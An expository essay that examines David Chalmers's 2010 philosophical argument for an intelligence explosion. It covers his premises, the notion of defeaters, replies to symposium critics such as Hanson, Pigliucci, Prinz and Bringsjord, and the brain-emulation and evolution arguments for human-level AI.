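# Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion: its premises, its defeaters and what it says about a superintelligence's power

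## What Chalmers set out to do and the idea he started from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. For decades afterwards, it was discussed mainly by futurists, science fiction writers and members of Internet forums. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who works mainly on consciousness, recast Good's reasoning as an argument with numbered premises in a long journal article, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

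The word "singularity" in Chalmers's title comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 opinion piece. Chalmers uses it to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Some people apply the word loosely to any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results, while others reserve it for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

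### Good's argument

Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to outdo any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers fills in the steps roughly like this:

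1. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design.
3. Humans designed the first such machine, so it is itself one of the machines that humans can design. It can therefore design something more intelligent than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that.
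5. If each machine does what it is capable of doing, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines results.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what machines could do, and events follow only if the condition in step 5 is met. Step 4 makes the large assumption that more intelligence means more design ability at every level, including levels far above any that people have observed. The steps also don't specify how large each improvement will be.

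Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage. He discusses control later in the paper, as a separate problem from whether the explosion will happen.

### The speed explosion

People often confuse Good's idea with a second one, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. It starts from the observation that computers double in speed at regular intervals, say every two years. If human-level AI takes over the design of processors, each doubling speeds up the designers as well as the processors, so the next doubling takes half as much calendar time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 web essay "Staring Into the Singularity" describes the sequence as two years to the first doubling, then one year, then six months,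 then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so on these assumptions speed passes every finite level within four years.

A more careful version already existed. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, counting its starting size as 1. He wrote *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Two equations connect them:

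d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

The first equation describes a community that grows as fast as money can buy new members. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173 a year, so that the human community alone would double the value of a computing dollar every four years, which was his estimate of the current pace. Together the equations give

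d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Here the growth rate of *c* depends on the square of *c*, so *c* reaches infinity at a finite date, which ordinary exponential growth never does. For *R* = 0.1, which on Solomonoff's cost estimates meant spending ten million dollars a year, this happens about eleven years after the start.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He kept a more modest claim from the calculation, that the community's capacity could plausibly grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. His model is also about more than speed, since what multiplies is the research capacity that money buys. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff's essay also covers a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

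When Yudkowsky posted his shorter version of the argument to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) soon objected that computer power does not equal smartness. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He thought nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, and he complained that the scenario included increases in speed but not in intelligence.

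That last complaint is close to the distinction Chalmers draws between an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, which he treats as logically independent. Each generation of machines could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to design. Or machines could run faster and faster without becoming more intelligent, and so reach the same results sooner. To keep the two ideas separate, he stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

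Gains in speed and intelligence reinforce each other, as Chalmers shows with an example. Suppose that within two subjective years (two years as the machine experiences them) a greater-than-human machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that its successors can all do the same. Without the gain in speed, ten generations would take twenty years and end with a machine about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. With it, the same ten generations would take slightly less than four years, and infinitely many more would follow before the fourth year ended.

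Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, or even just a finite supply of energy, would eventually stop a speed explosion. But he argues that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that stopped at those limits could still go far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time. His argument for superintelligence does not need a speed explosion. He uses fast hardware only as a reason to expect the later steps to follow soon after the earlier ones.

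### From a conference talk to a symposium

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to critics, Chalmers recalls first thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt that he had invented the idea, though he suspects he had picked it up from others. He first came across the word "singularity" in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website.

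Chalmers wrote the paper after he was invited to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. The Singularity Institute, an independent organisation concerned with advanced AI, ran the summit, and KurzweilAI (2009) advertised Chalmers as one of the event's two headline speakers. David Wood (2009) described the talk in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* the day after hearing it. The slides included Good's passage and the labels AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers also ranked four routes to machine intelligence and said he thought simulated evolution the most likely to succeed. He was less definite in the published paper, where he doubts that programmers will succeed by writing an AI directly but rules out none of the other routes.

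Chalmers put a written version online in 2010 and called himself "still an amateur on these topics" in the announcement. He kept presenting the material that year, including at a consciousness conference in Tucson and in a public lecture at Oxford on 10 May, for which the Oxford Martin School (2010) published his abstract. The article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Its first part covers the argument for an intelligence explosion, and its second part covers how to make a good outcome more likely. The rest is about uploading, meaning the transfer of a human mind to a computer, and whether personal identity would survive it.

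Chalmers claimed little originality for his themes, which he wrote had been discussed many times, mostly outside universities. He wanted to test the subject's foundations and bring it to philosophers and scientists. Uziel Awret (2012), who edited the symposium on the paper, credits him with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea. The two had agreed on the project at a party at the end of the Tucson conference. Awret then gathered invited and submitted commentaries, which filled two issues of the journal in 2012, and Chalmers answered them the same year.

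Chalmers sorted the 26 articles by attitude to an intelligence explosion. He found about four wholehearted supporters and about eleven others who leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three authors seemed to him mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly sceptical. These figures add up to 25 and leave out Richard Brown's article, which is mainly about consciousness.

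The count is weak evidence of informed opinion in general, since people who write for a symposium are not a random sample, and by Chalmers's estimate only about twelve of the articles dealt mainly with whether AI or an intelligence explosion would happen at all. The AI researchers who took part were themselves divided. Of the eight, Chalmers placed three (Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber) among the wholehearted supporters and two (Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott) among the wholehearted sceptics.

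### Why he used premises

Readers who find the idea absurd can dismiss Good's paragraph without saying what is wrong with it, and Chalmers wanted to make that harder. If the argument has explicit premises and the conclusion follows from them, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a specific premise, and others can examine what rejecting it implies. For example, a critic might have to hold that human intelligence happens to be at or near the highest level any system can reach. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim that needs its own support.

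Chalmers says he will not try to give knockdown arguments. He accepts that his discussion is speculative, but thinks one can reason about speculative outcomes "with at least a modicum of rigor". He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which sets aside cases where something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

Two years later he judged that the plan had been "partially successful". He thought that three of the seven wholehearted sceptics (Selmer Bringsjord, McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky) had engaged with the arguments in detail, and that the other four had not really done so. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for instance, worried that machines would lack understanding. Chalmers replied that one could equate intelligence with understanding and run the same argument again, so her worry did not yet show which premise to give up. Some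 of the critics might dispute his verdict, but this reply is a fair example of how he meant to use the format to ask critics which premise they rejected.

### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers's argument uses three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His definition of AI is stricter than everyday usage, since most of the software that people call AI would not have met it in 2010. He measures human intelligence by present-day standards and counts a person with computer implants in the brain as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced human could qualify as AI+.

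All three definitions require that intelligence exists and can be compared across very different systems. The definition of AI+ requires only that systems can be ranked, but the definition of AI++ also compares the distances between them, which a ranking alone does not provide. The size of the distance required for AI++ is also rather loosely defined, and Awret's summary of the paper replaces the mouse with an ant. Chalmers provisionally assumes a measure that assigns every system a value, and he later offers a version of the argument that does not need one.

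Chalmers stipulates that this measure of intelligence depends only on behaviour and dispositions to behave, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or would produce in given circumstances. He does so because of an objection to AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had each argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind or real intelligence. If "intelligence" in the premises required consciousness or inner understanding, Chalmers would have to settle that dispute first, but the behavioural measure allows him to set it aside. A system whose outputs are those of a superintelligence counts as one whether or not it is conscious, and Chalmers argues that it would transform the world in either case.

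The stipulation makes the premises easier to defend but weakens the conclusion. Someone who accepts every step is committed to there being machines with superintelligent outputs, but not to any view about whether those machines have experiences. Later in the paper, Chalmers defends the view that a system with the same internal computational structure as a human brain would be conscious too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett read the whole article as being, underneath, about Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Chalmers called this a misreading and said that his views on consciousness play only a marginal role. He is right about the argument for an intelligence explosion, since a reader who rejects all of those views would still have to show that a premise is false in order to reject the conclusion.

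## Writing the argument out as premises that hold "absent defeaters"

Chalmers begins by reducing Good's paragraph to two premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI+.
2. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
3. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Good describes what an ultraintelligent machine could do but gives no reason to believe that someone will build one. Chalmers makes it a separate premise that someone will. He notes that people often find this premise plausible, but says it needs independent support because Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines supports only the second premise.

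The rewrite also changes the conclusion. Good concluded that there would be an explosion, which is a process, whereas line 3 requires only that superintelligence exist at some time. Line 3 would be true even if superintelligence took ten thousand years to arrive. The time clauses in the fuller version restore the suddenness.

### The version with three premises

Chalmers then splits the claim that there will be AI+ into two steps, and adds qualifications about timing and about defeaters:

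1. Equivalence premise: there will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. Extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

Each premise is named for what happens at that step. Machines become at least equivalent to humans in intelligence, then someone extends them beyond the human range, and then their intelligence grows enormously. Chalmers has to argue for the first two premises himself. He bases the equivalence premise on the possibility of copying what brains and evolution do, and the extension premise on the way people improve most technologies after inventing them.

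Splitting the claim lets critics specify more exactly which part they reject. Someone might believe that people will one day simulate a human brain on a computer, but doubt that this would teach them how to make a better one. In the two-premise version, this person rejects the same premise as someone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible. In the longer version, the first person rejects the extension premise and the second rejects the equivalence premise, so their objections need different answers.

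The conclusion follows as long as "absent defeaters" means the same thing in every premise, namely that no defeater occurs at any stage between now and superintelligence. If it meant something looser, such as "normally", the conclusion might not follow, because three events that would each normally follow the one before may not normally all happen.

### What the time clauses do

Chalmers gives rough values for the time clauses, though he says the precise values are not too important. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, which he treats as close enough to "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so.

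Earlier writers made much bolder predictions. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 essay that an intelligence explosion would happen by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have since passed.

Chalmers distrusted the methods behind such dates. Some writers extended trends in hardware, but he thought software was the bigger bottleneck because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Others estimated when it would be possible to emulate a human brain, meaning to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, but he sensed that most neuroscientists found those estimates too optimistic. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of writing,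 although he put the probability of it arriving before 2100 at over one half.

"Within centuries" is an upper limit, so superintelligence could also arrive next year. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) overlooks this when he infers from the time frame that no one now alive will live to see superintelligence unless people find ways to extend life dramatically. If Chalmers is right that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2100, and the later steps take decades at most, a child born in 2010 might well live to see superintelligence.

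The generous time limit makes the equivalence premise easier to defend. When Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate before long, Chalmers answered with a rough schedule. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for any important structure that remained, and one more for the body and its surroundings. These "seat-of-the-pants estimates", as he called them, would not support a prediction of human-level AI within thirty years. The drawback of such a long limit is that hardly anyone alive today can expect to see the premise fail.

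Chalmers is again being cautious when he says "soon after". He thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps, and notes that some people would say days for the last one. He finds it natural to think that AI+ will come shortly after AI, partly because computer technology has always advanced quickly.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the talk in New York in 2009, had already accused him of extrapolating from the growth of computing power without understanding what produces intelligence. Richard Brown, who was also there, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument did not depend on extrapolation. As he understood it, Chalmers was reasoning that evolution produced human intelligence blindly, so people should be able to do at least as well on purpose. Brown is right about the equivalence premise, and Chalmers says in the published paper that hardware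 trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive. But the "soon after" in the extension premise does depend on the past pace of computing, so Pigliucci had a point there.

### Hanson's complaint that the conclusion is too weak

Robin Hanson, the economist who had objected to Yudkowsky's doublings in 1996, complained in his article for the symposium that the argument concludes too little, whereas most critics think it concludes too much.

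Hanson's reason was that intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, and cultural development has increased what people can do together by much more. He argued that these trends would eventually lead to superintelligence if they continued. If so, a reader could accept Chalmers's conclusion without relying on any of Chalmers's premises.

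Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points a decade, scores rise by 90 points in 300 years, which would bring the average from 100 to about 190 on today's scale. If scores follow a normal curve with the usual standard deviation of 15, only about one person in a billion reaches that level now. Three centuries of the Flynn effect would therefore make the average person about as intelligent as the most intelligent people alive today. Chalmers concludes that the effect could at best bring people to the level of AI+ within centuries. That gain is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

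This works well against the Flynn effect but less well against the rest of Hanson's case. Chalmers grants that economic and cultural development may be more powerful, and notes that Hanson sees an increase over the last 100,000 years comparable to the difference between a mouse and a human. He objects that Hanson gives no argument for fitting another such increase into a few centuries. Hanson did give a rough one. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and that the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Another speed-up on the same scale would cut the doubling time to a few months.

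Any such speed-up is uncertain. If one did happen, AI systems designing better AI systems might be the cause, and then Hanson's trend would include the process that Chalmers describes. Either way, Hanson questions whether anyone needs the argument without disputing its soundness, so his objection doesn't affect any of the three premises.

### What counts as a defeater

The other qualification, "absent defeaters", appears in every line of the argument. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For instance, a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that an intelligence explosion would be bad and prevent the research. Because the definition covers artificial systems too, an AI+'s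 decision not to build a successor would also be a defeater.

Chalmers sets these possibilities aside because he doesn't think considerations internal to artificial intelligence can rule them out. An expert on learning algorithms may have a view on whether a method will keep improving, but that expertise doesn't help predict a nuclear war. He adds that people might argue about how likely such events are on other grounds.

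Because the definition refers to "capacities", a defeater must block a capacity that someone or something already has. If people tried for centuries to build a human-level AI and failed because the task was beyond them, no defeater would have caused the failure, since they never had the capacity. Chalmers points out that he is not defining a defeater as anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would make his conclusion "near-trivial".

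Short summaries tend to omit part of Chalmers's definition of a defeater. In the comments under his post, Brown describes Chalmers as expecting an intelligence explosion unless there is a catastrophe or people actively try to stop it. Prinz gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples. If everyone lost interest in AI and no explosion happened, Brown's version would be false, because there was no catastrophe and nobody tried to stop it. Chalmers's own claim would still hold, because he counts disinclination as a defeater. Each additional defeater makes his conclusion harder to refute but less informative.

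### From "can" to "will"

Chalmers states the principle behind the definition in a footnote to it. Someone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. For example, a pianist who can play a certain sonata, wants to play it now and is sitting at a working piano will play it. If she can play it but doesn't, either she doesn't want to enough or her circumstances are unfavourable. Chalmers likewise divides defeaters into motivational and situational ones.

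He needs this principle because his evidence is about what people and machines will be able to do, while his conclusions are about what will happen. His emulation argument for the equivalence premise is a good example:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they do emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

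The argument has a gap between lines 2 and 3, since having the capacity to emulate brains is not the same as emulating one. Chalmers fills it with what he calls a "definitional claim", that systems will manifest their relevant capacities absent defeaters. He fills the same gap in his other sub-arguments in the same way.

| Sub-argument | The capacity | Who has to use it | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
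| Emulation | To simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour | Humans | AI |
| Evolution | To produce deliberately the level of intelligence that evolution produced blindly | Humans | AI |
| Extension | To improve the method that produced AI | Humans | AI+ |
| Amplification | To create a system significantly more intelligent than oneself | Each AI+ system in turn | AI++ |

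In the amplification argument, Chalmers imagines a series of systems, each created by the one before and significantly more intelligent than it. He uses three claims to get from any system in the series to the next. The first is that each system is more intelligent than its creator, which is true by definition. The second is the principle about capacities, which he also labels definitional. The third is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create. Only the third claim is substantive, and it is about what the system can do. The argument gives no evidence that the system will want to do it.

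Chalmers also has to apply the principle again for each generation. If superintelligence is twenty generations away, twenty different systems have to be willing and able to build a successor. People have long experience of what motivates other people to develop a technology, but none of what motivates machines more intelligent than any human. "Absent defeaters" therefore covers many more unknowns in the amplification premise than in the equivalence premise.

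The principle is hard to deny, partly because of the words "sufficiently" and "reasonably". Whenever someone fails to do something they are able to do, one can say that they were not sufficiently motivated or that their circumstances were not favourable enough. The step from "can" to "will" is therefore secure, but it adds no information about the world.

The condition "absent defeaters" also requires motivation, though the phrase suggests only that nothing goes wrong. A capacity leads to action only if someone is motivated to use it, and Chalmers counts missing motivation as a defeater. So at every stage, somebody who is able to build the next system has to want it enough to go ahead despite the drawbacks. A forecaster would normally have to argue that this will happen, but Chalmers has made it part of the condition.

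### Pigliucci's charge that the argument is trivial

Pigliucci also objected to the defeaters. When someone asked about them after the 2009 talk, he understood Chalmers to say that a defeater is more or less anything humans or nature could do to hinder the development of AI. Without a classification and analysis of defeaters, he wrote, the argument amounts to saying that X is true unless something proves X untrue, which one can say about any X.

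Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about ceteris paribus laws, generalisations that hold "other things being equal". An example is that the price of a product rises with demand if supply stays constant. According to *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, fervent opponents of such laws complain that "All Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus" may mean only "All Fs are Gs, unless not".

Marc Lange (2002) defends claims with open-ended exceptions, using an example from the eighteenth-century British navy. Only aristocrats were commissioned officers, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had been especially gallant as a common sailor, "or something like that". The list has no definite end, but Lange finds the claim meaningful because people share an understanding of which cases are relevantly like those listed. They can therefore tell an excusable exception from a real counterexample.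 If the navy had regularly commissioned bakers' sons who had no patron and no record of gallantry, the claim would have been false.

Chalmers's published definition states what counts as a defeater, so readers don't have to rely on a shared understanding of the term. They can test whether his argument is trivial by looking for a case in which superintelligence fails to arrive and no defeater is responsible. Such cases are easy to describe. If people try for centuries to build human-level AI and the task is beyond them, the equivalence premise is false. The amplification premise is false if people do reach AI+ and each machine builds the best successor it can, but the improvements shrink every time and stop well short of superintelligence. No defeater is responsible in that case, because the machines have used their capacities fully. Chalmers therefore classes diminishing returns as a structural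 obstacle, meaning a reason why no relevant capacity amplifies itself, rather than as a defeater.

Some critics object in this way. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, so increases in machine intelligence will eventually bring less than proportionate increases in the ability to design the next machine. If he is right, the amplification premise fails even without a war or a ban and with everyone involved trying their best, which could not happen if the premise claimed only "X, unless not X".

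Pigliucci's charge depended on Chalmers giving no classification of defeaters. The paper contains one, so the charge fails against the paper, although it may have been fair to the answer Pigliucci heard.

Pigliucci was still right that the qualification excuses a great deal. Wars, bans, bankruptcies and lack of interest could all prevent an intelligence explosion, and none of them would count against the argument. Chalmers himself is inclined to think that defeaters are a more serious obstacle than anything that would make a premise false. He has therefore argued for the premises and left what he finds more doubtful to the condition. The definition of a defeater is also imprecise. A shortage of resources can count either as blocking a capacity or as showing that nobody had it, so a determined defender could excuse a failed premise by calling the shortage a defeater.

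### A conditional conclusion

Prinz's objections show how little the argument implies about what will happen. Brown reports that Prinz, at a seminar on the paper, called human extinction more likely than an intelligence explosion. His possible causes included an alien attack, a global pandemic, a science experiment gone wrong and a depressed teenager with a "nanonuke". Prinz also argued that people are probably living in a simulation, and that its superintelligent creators are likely to destroy them before they become a threat. On this view, we can predict that a defeater will occur.

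Chalmers found flaws in the argument about simulation. He answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" to the suggestion that humanity may destroy itself in more ordinary ways, and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be an intelligence explosion absent defeaters. The two positions are compatible, because Prinz could be right that people will die out before they build a superintelligence even if they would have built one had they survived and wanted to.

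The argument does not establish that superintelligence is likely, although Prinz, in his summary of the paper, describes it as "likely, but not quite inevitable". To get a probability, a reader must also estimate how probable it is that all three premises are true, and how probable it is that no defeater occurs if they are. Multiplying the two gives a minimum for the probability that superintelligence arrives within the time limit, because it might also arrive by a route outside the argument, or after a defeater that caused a short delay.

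Suppose two readers are both 80% confident in Chalmers's premises. One thinks there is a 50% chance that no defeater will occur, and gets a minimum of 40%. The other puts that chance at 5%, and gets a minimum of 4%. Their minimums differ because they disagree about whether people and machines will go on wanting to build more intelligent systems, and whether circumstances will allow it.

Chalmers does not give the missing figures. His estimate of over one half is for human-level AI before 2100, not for superintelligence. He says only that the most likely defeaters are motivational and that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any. He accepts that anyone who claims outright that there will be an intelligence explosion must argue that no defeaters will occur. But his practical advice depends only on a small probability. He writes in his reply that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence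 explosion in the next century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now.

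## Testing the first two premises: human-level AI and the step beyond it

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise, the claim that there will be AI before long. One starts from the human brain and the other from the evolutionary process that produced it.

### Copying the brain

With the support for each premise filled in, the emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one.
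2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine. Simulating its microphysical processes closely enough would do it, and people keep getting better at simulating biological systems.
3. If people emulate the brain, there will be AI. An emulation by definition reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

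The first premise rules out the view that something non-physical steers the brain in a way nobody could reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He doesn't think the matter is entirely settled, though.

Several older objections grant that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could match it. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus held that it does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional program, or even a computer. If brains use unusual quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. Dreyfus's objection has since lost most of its force because the neural networks behind today's AI don't follow hand-written symbolic rules.

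Arkady Plotnitsky objected to the second premise. According to Awret, he denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers answered with his rough three-century schedule for emulation. That addresses the concern that emulation will take too long, but Plotnitsky could reply that more time doesn't help if the required precision is unattainable. However, the argument doesn't require arbitrary precision, because an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. A model that ignores most of what individual molecules do might manage that. Whether it could is a question for neuroscience, because it depends on how much of the brain's fine detail matters to intelligence.

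A more recent book, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claims that people cannot perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the book shows only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques. This reply alone would not be enough for Chalmers, since he needs emulation to be practical within centuries. But current techniques may improve, and his argument does not require a perfect model.

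### Computational classes and self-knowledge

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord based his objections on the theory of computation. Ordinary computers are Turing-level machines, while hypothetical super-Turing machines could compute things that no ordinary program can. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord's main argument is that a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing one, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI never reaches AI++. A second argument, against the equivalence premise, is that humans are super-Turing and AI is limited to the Turing level, so AI never becomes as intelligent as people.

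Chalmers answers Bringsjord's main argument by pointing out that computational class doesn't determine intelligence. If humans are Turing-level, mice, apes and Einstein all fall in the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it. The impossibility result also covers only a narrow kind of creation, in which the machine has only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs to work with. If nature contains non-computational processes, a machine that can observe and manipulate them might assemble a super-Turing device.

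In reply to the second argument, Chalmers finds little reason to believe that humans are super-Turing. If they are, some natural process in the brain presumably makes them so, and engineers might use it too. Bringsjord would have to show that brains can exploit something no artefact can, which a theorem about Turing machines doesn't do.

In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord still calls the idea of machines creating ever smarter machines a mathematical impossibility, and says that the logician Kurt Gödel thought so too. A theorem about computational classes could establish that impossibility only if "smarter" meant "in a higher class", but Chalmers uses the word in a much more ordinary sense.

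The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the less technical objection that existing AI was far from human level, and that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that the distance might count against predictions of AI within years or perhaps decades, but hardly against one that allows centuries. He also denied that builders need to understand intelligence first. They could copy a brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy. Learning or artificial evolution could also produce intelligence by a route unlike the human one. Later events favour Chalmers on this point, since developers have trained systems that write working programs and discuss almost any subject, yet still understand only part of how those systems do it.

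### The argument from evolution

The second argument for the equivalence premise is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and non-miraculously.
2. If evolution did this, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Line 2 assumes that people should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did because they have foresight. Chalmers added "mechanically and non-miraculously" so that anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject line 1.

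Plotnitsky's worry about complexity also applies here, and Chalmers found it harder to answer, since hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than one brain. He replied that any process that produces an intelligent system would be enough, even if it resembles evolution in no other way. He had no proof that such a process is within reach, but said he would be surprised if it were not.

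Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to estimate what repeating the history would cost. They put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10²⁵, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. Their answer was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would add roughly fifteen zeros and only just reach the bottom of the range. (The bottom is probably too low. The cheapest neuron models they list need about one operation a second, which gives 10³⁴.)

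Engineers could avoid much of this work. They don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection is for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought these advantages might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no way to tell which. They doubted that an argument based on rerunning evolution could succeed. In a looser version of the argument, evolution's success is a sign that the problem isn't too hard for clever engineers. But this version requires an independent reason for optimism about engineers, and a strong enough reason would make the argument from evolution unnecessary.

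### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain why its evolution on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, since there are no observers on the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

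How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Someone who knows these rules finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

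- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Heads guaranteed a room number of ten or below and tails made it a 1% chance, so she gives heads a probability of 100/101.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that existing at all favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails was therefore a hundred times likelier than heads before she saw her room number. The number cancels this out, and she ends up at even odds.

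The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies many more observers. A person who began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses above would conclude that easy evolution is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Chalmers is "fairly sympathetic" to this assumption, but readers may reasonably hesitate, because almost no biological evidence could outweigh a factor of that size. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives the existence of infinitely many observers like us a probability above zero should become certain of it.

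Without the Self-Indication Assumption, one needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. Shulman and Bostrom find some in animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Intelligence also evolved independently in crows and elephants. Human observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in octopuses. Chalmers also accepts this evidence.

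*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, slightly overstates the case when it describes the animal evidence as unbiased. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so the intelligence of the whole group could depend on one very lucky step. No other living species has reached human level, although Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to get there may prevent others from following. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

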